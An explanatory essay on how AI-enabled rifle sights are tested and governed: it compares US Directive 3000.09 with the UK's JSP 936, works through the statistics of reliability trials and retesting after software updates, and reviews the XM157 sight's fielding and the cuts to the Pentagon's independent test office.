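Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons skip this review but must meet the same testing rules. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, and the waiver clause does not mention the testing rules. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

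The UK Ministry of Defence's rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Even the compulsory requirements allow some flexibility, because the cover note describes the document as an "aiming point" and includes instructions for teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will.

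| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Testing must give "sufficient confidence" | Teams must set targets and demonstrate them, with more confidence where failure is riskier |
| Controls and status | Controls must be understandable to trained operators, and feedback on status transparent | Models should give explanations and measures of uncertainty that their users understand |
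| Traceability | Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and its data sources | Teams must record where data came from, and should be able to trace the program back to its requirements |
| Retesting | Changes must undergo "appropriate" testing | Tests after an update must cover both old and new behaviour |
| Operators | Training must cover the system's capabilities and limits | Teams must define the conditions of use and tell operators; training should help users calibrate their trust |

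Both documents are internal policy. They bind the ministries' own staff, and the ministries can rewrite them.

The directive defines a failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, whether from human error, a coding mistake, jamming or a decoy. This definition covers many unexplained misses. But the main purpose of reducing failures under the directive is to make unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to hit, acceptably rare. A sight that harmlessly misses half the drones it fires at would conflict little with that purpose.

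JSP 936 accepts that an individual decision by a machine-learning system may be impossible to explain, and relies instead on testing to establish the overall risk, much as the philosopher Wood recommends. The tests then have to be good enough to make up for the missing explanations.

### Rules that may change

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the American directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

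The memorandum also covers software updates, directing agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It distinguishes reliability, which is performing without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which is maintaining performance even outside the intended conditions. For example, a sight that is reliable at noon may not be robust to fog.

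A Senate committee has proposed turning part of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require weapons to record how they selected targets. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could help a crew find out whether other units have seen the same fault, but the draft is not yet binding.

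NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as The Cove quotes them. This wording is too general for a tester to use as a pass mark.

International rules are further off. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* traces the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons to a 2013 mandate and describes continuing disagreement over what the term covers. Partly because of this disagreement, governments have not met the goal, set in the UN's New Agenda for Peace, of a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In November 2026 they decided in Geneva to begin drafting rules, but they have not yet decided what legal force the rules will have. Even a binding text on autonomous weapons might not apply to a rifle sight whose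 user picks the target.

### What 45 successes prove

A reliability demonstration turns "sufficient confidence" into a number of trials. Suppose a service wants to show with 90 per cent confidence that a sight works in at least 95 per cent of engagements, and it will accept no failures. As with the 17 hits at Munster, the chance of n successes in a row at a true rate of 95 per cent is 0.95ⁿ, and the service needs that chance to be 10 per cent or less:

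n ≥ ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) = 44.9

The test requires 45 successes without a failure. A sight that is less than 95 per cent reliable would pass it less than 10 per cent of the time.

Good sights often fail the test too. A sight that works 98 per cent of the time, comfortably above the requirement, has only a 40 per cent chance of getting through 45 trials without a failure. A service can make the test fairer by allowing one or two failures, but it then needs more trials for the same confidence.

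| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 98% reliable sight passes | Chance that a 99% reliable sight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40% | 64% |
| 1 | 77 | 54% | 82% |
| 2 | 105 | 65% | 91% |

The service has to set the number of allowed failures before testing begins and count every attempt. If a manufacturer may repeat the 45-trial test until its sight passes, a sight that is exactly 95 per cent reliable has a 41 per cent chance of passing within five attempts.

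It also has to define success. For a sight, success might mean that the lock held and the aim point was correct, whether or not the bullet hit. In the earlier example, a rifle with correct control hit a small drone 67.5 per cent of the time. If the sight works in 95 per cent of engagements, the hit probability is about 64 per cent, ignoring lucky hits. A soldier who hears "95 per cent reliable" would therefore be wrong to expect 19 hits in 20. Measuring the hit probability itself takes more shots, about 320 to estimate a rate near 70 per cent to within five percentage points.

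The result applies only to the conditions tested, which is its biggest limit. Suppose a sight never fails in daylight but fails in 40 per cent of engagements at dusk. If only three of the 45 trials take place at dusk, the sight will pass the test about one time in five. Testing every combination of four kinds of light, three ranges and two kinds of target would take 24 sets of 45 trials, or 1,080 in all. Spreading 45 trials over the 24 combinations leaves fewer than two for each, and even two successes out of two are compatible with a reliability as low as 32 per cent.

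Browne and Bailey conclude that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, while a physical system might need only a few test conditions. They admit that this takes time and money. Simulation makes that many tests affordable, but the simulated fog and trees have to resemble real ones closely enough to cause the same errors in the software.

The proof needed depends on the function. Soldiers may reasonably want a sight that clearly beats an unaided rifle long before anyone has measured its hit rate precisely. JSP 936 similarly allows a team to aim for performance at least equivalent to what the AI replaces, if the old standard is still acceptable. A fault that could point a gun at its own crew calls for stricter testing. Showing with 90 per cent confidence that it occurs in less than one engagement in 1,000 takes 2,302 trials without an occurrence, most of which would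 have to be simulations or use an unloaded weapon.

### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly, the 45 successes are evidence only about the software version that produced them. How much of that evidence still applies after an update depends on what the update changed. If it changed only the colour of the tracking box, nearly all of the evidence still applies. If it retrained the recognition model, the evidence about the barrel, the laser and the ammunition still applies, but the evidence that the lock stays on a drone does not. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready when soldiers received it can become "un-ready" after retraining.

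A full retest, which repeats the original trials with the new version, gives the strongest evidence because it includes the real camera, processor and shooter. But it would use 45 loitering munitions, far more than a small unit has, and if the manufacturer updates the model every week, the service will never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

Regression tests are cheaper. The service keeps recordings of past engagements, works out the right answer for each, and runs the old and new versions on the same pictures. Suppose it has 3,000 recordings (the figures are invented):

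| Recordings | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight (2,700) | 2,580 (96%) | 2,655 (98%) |
| Dusk (300) | 270 (90%) | 225 (75%) |
| All (3,000) | 2,850 (95%) | 2,880 (96%) |

The new version is better on average but much worse at dusk. One possible cause is what JSP 936 calls "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one. A service that looked only at the bottom row would release the update, and soldiers using the sight at dusk would miss more often.

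Recordings can also show that little has changed. If both versions give the same answer on all 3,000 recorded scenes, the service can be 95 per cent confident that they differ in fewer than one in 1,000 similar scenes. But the recordings cover only conditions that have already occurred. They can't show what a munition's camera would have seen if the new software had steered it differently, or whether that software runs too slowly on a hot processor.

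In a limited release, a few units receive the update while the rest keep the old version. This tests the software in real conditions, with ordinary users and possibly against an enemy. If 20 soldiers fire ten shots each, a fault that affects one shot in 100 has an 87 per cent chance of occurring at least once, but one that affects one shot in 1,000 has only an 18 per cent chance. The fault will usually look like any other miss, so the service will learn little from the release unless the sights keep logs and somebody reads them. The first units also bear the risk, so they need to know that they have the new version and how to go back to the old one.

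| Option | Best at finding | Likely to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | Faults in the whole weapon under the tested conditions | Rare faults and untested conditions |
| Regression tests | Lost abilities, across thousands of recorded scenes | Timing faults, new scenes, changed flight paths |
| Limited release | Problems that nobody thought to test | Rare faults, and any fault that leaves no log |

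For a retrained model, a sensible order is to run the recordings first, then a short live test, then a limited release. Ten shots are enough for the live test if its purpose is to catch gross faults. A sight that works 60 per cent of the time would work on all ten shots less than 1 per cent of the time, but one that works 90 per cent of the time would do so 35 per cent of the time.

Directive 3000.09 broadly supports this approach but does not prescribe the steps. It directs testers to use automated tools whenever feasible and to check that an update has not degraded critical safety features. Each new "operating state" needs its own tailored tests, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. These rules suit software with distinct modes better than learned perception, because retraining may change what a sight locks on to without changing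 how it moves from searching to locked to firing.

The directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. But after each correction, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. One possible remedy is incremental certification, in which an authority examines only what has changed and what the change could affect. Sofia and colleagues list it among the things that defence researchers and industry should demonstrate between 2027 and 2029, so services can't yet rely on it.

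### The XM157 rifle sight

The US Army issued the XM157, a sight that computes an aim point but does not control the trigger, before finishing tests with soldiers. The sight went through a rapid fielding programme, and an urgent release allowed the Army to issue it in March 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Cold-weather test in Alaska |
| March 2024 | Urgent release; the Army begins issuing the sight |
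| August 2024 | Parachute tests at Fort Bragg |
| October 2024 | Operational assessment at Fort Campbell |
| January 2025 | DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2024 |
| June 2025 | DOT&E's early fielding report |
| July 2025 | DOT&E ends its oversight of operational testing |
| March 2026 | DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 |

Soldiers therefore had the sight seven months before the operational assessment and 15 months before the Pentagon's test office reported on it in detail.

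The first of the two annual reports, DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025), criticised the sight's usability. Soldiers "assessed the usability of the XM157 as below average/failing", according to *Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings* (2025). By early 2025 the office had also reported a low probability that the sight would complete a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. "Low" could cover a wide range of probabilities. If critical failures occurred at random, on average once every 72 hours, 37 per cent of missions would pass without one. To raise that to 95 per cent, the average time between failures would have to be about 1,400 hours.

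A year later, DOT&E found that soldiers consistently qualified with the new weapons and could engage targets at extended distances. But it still wanted better reliability, safety and cold-weather performance, and complaints about the sight's ergonomics "persisted". Most M250 automatic rifles with the sight lost their zero in both the operational assessment and the parachute test. The office did not report this problem with the M7 rifle, which carries the same sight, so the M250's recoil or mount may be part of the cause.

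The lost zero is the report's most useful finding for a soldier with an M250, but it lacks the numbers the soldier would need. "Most" could mean six weapons in ten or 58 in 60, and the office did not publish how far the aim shifted or after how many rounds. A shift of one milliradian moves a shot 30 centimetres at 300 metres, enough to miss a person partly behind cover, while a tenth of that would hardly matter.

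In 2026, the office recommended only that the Army carry out the recommendations of the June 2025 report. Its public summary does not list them or show which ones the Army has acted on, so an outsider can't tell whether the sight soldiers receive today has the same faults. The Army planned to move the sight from rapid fielding to a regular acquisition programme in spring 2026.

Issuing the sight early was defensible, because soldiers could apparently hit distant targets with it and use by real units reveals problems that a test range does not. It would have been more defensible if the Army had told units about the known faults when it issued the sight. Soldiers who know that the M250 tends to lose zero can check it before a mission; otherwise, they may blame the ballistic computer or their own shooting when they miss.

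### Fewer people to check the tests

The Army ran the XM157 trials, while DOT&E approved the plans, observed the tests and reported on them. The office is thus mainly an independent check on the services' tests of their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the cuts would save over $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

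The services can still test their weapons despite the cuts. But a service that has promised to issue a weapon by a certain date has a reason to read its own results generously, and the Bureau of Ordnance did so with the Mark 14 torpedo for 18 months. Directive 3000.09 also leaves it to DOT&E to direct how much further testing an updated weapon needs. With half the staff and many more software versions, the office will have to leave more of those decisions to the services.

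DOT&E dropped the XM157 from operational test oversight two months after Hegseth's order. It said this was because operational testing was complete, and it has published nothing that connects the decision to the order.

The office may shrink further. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, although the Senate committee's draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. Carroll Quade signed DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) while performing the director's duties. Hegseth is trying to speed up purchases, and guidance from November 2026 aims to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval could get useful sights to soldiers sooner, but it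 makes evidence gathered once a weapon is in use more important.

### What reaches the soldier

Published test results rarely let a soldier estimate the probability of a hit. The XM157 summary contains no hit rate at any distance, and the German procurement office did not disclose how many shots its drone trials involved. Units may receive better figures in manuals and training that outsiders can't see. But the soldiers who answered the Picatinny questionnaires still asked for success rates and effective ranges, which suggests that such figures do not reach everyone who wants them.

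The rules do not clearly require operators to be given hit rates for specific conditions. An American service has to teach operators a weapon's limits, and a British team has to tell them which conditions it designed the AI for. Both could comply with a sentence such as "performance may be reduced in low light", but a soldier couldn't tell from that whether to expect eight hits in ten at dusk or two.

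A short table would be enough. The figures below are invented, for shots at a small drone 150 metres away:

| Conditions, software version 4.2 | Hits in test | Plausible hit probability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering, daylight | 27 of 30 | 73–98% |
| Crossing, daylight | 18 of 30 | 41–77% |
| Crossing in front of trees, dusk | 6 of 30 | 8–39% |
| Any drone in fog | Not tested | Unknown |

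The overall hit rate of 57 per cent fits only the middle row. The soldier also needs the version number, because the table may be out of date after an update to 4.3. The soldier needs the empty row for fog as well, because it shows that there are no results for fog, which a single average would hide.

Such a table needs the same secrecy as a log, but armed forces already trust soldiers with the weapon and with radio codes. A restricted card in the sight's case would also reveal less than a captured sight would. If even that is too risky, the card could use "usually hits", "hits about half the time" and "usually misses" instead of percentages.
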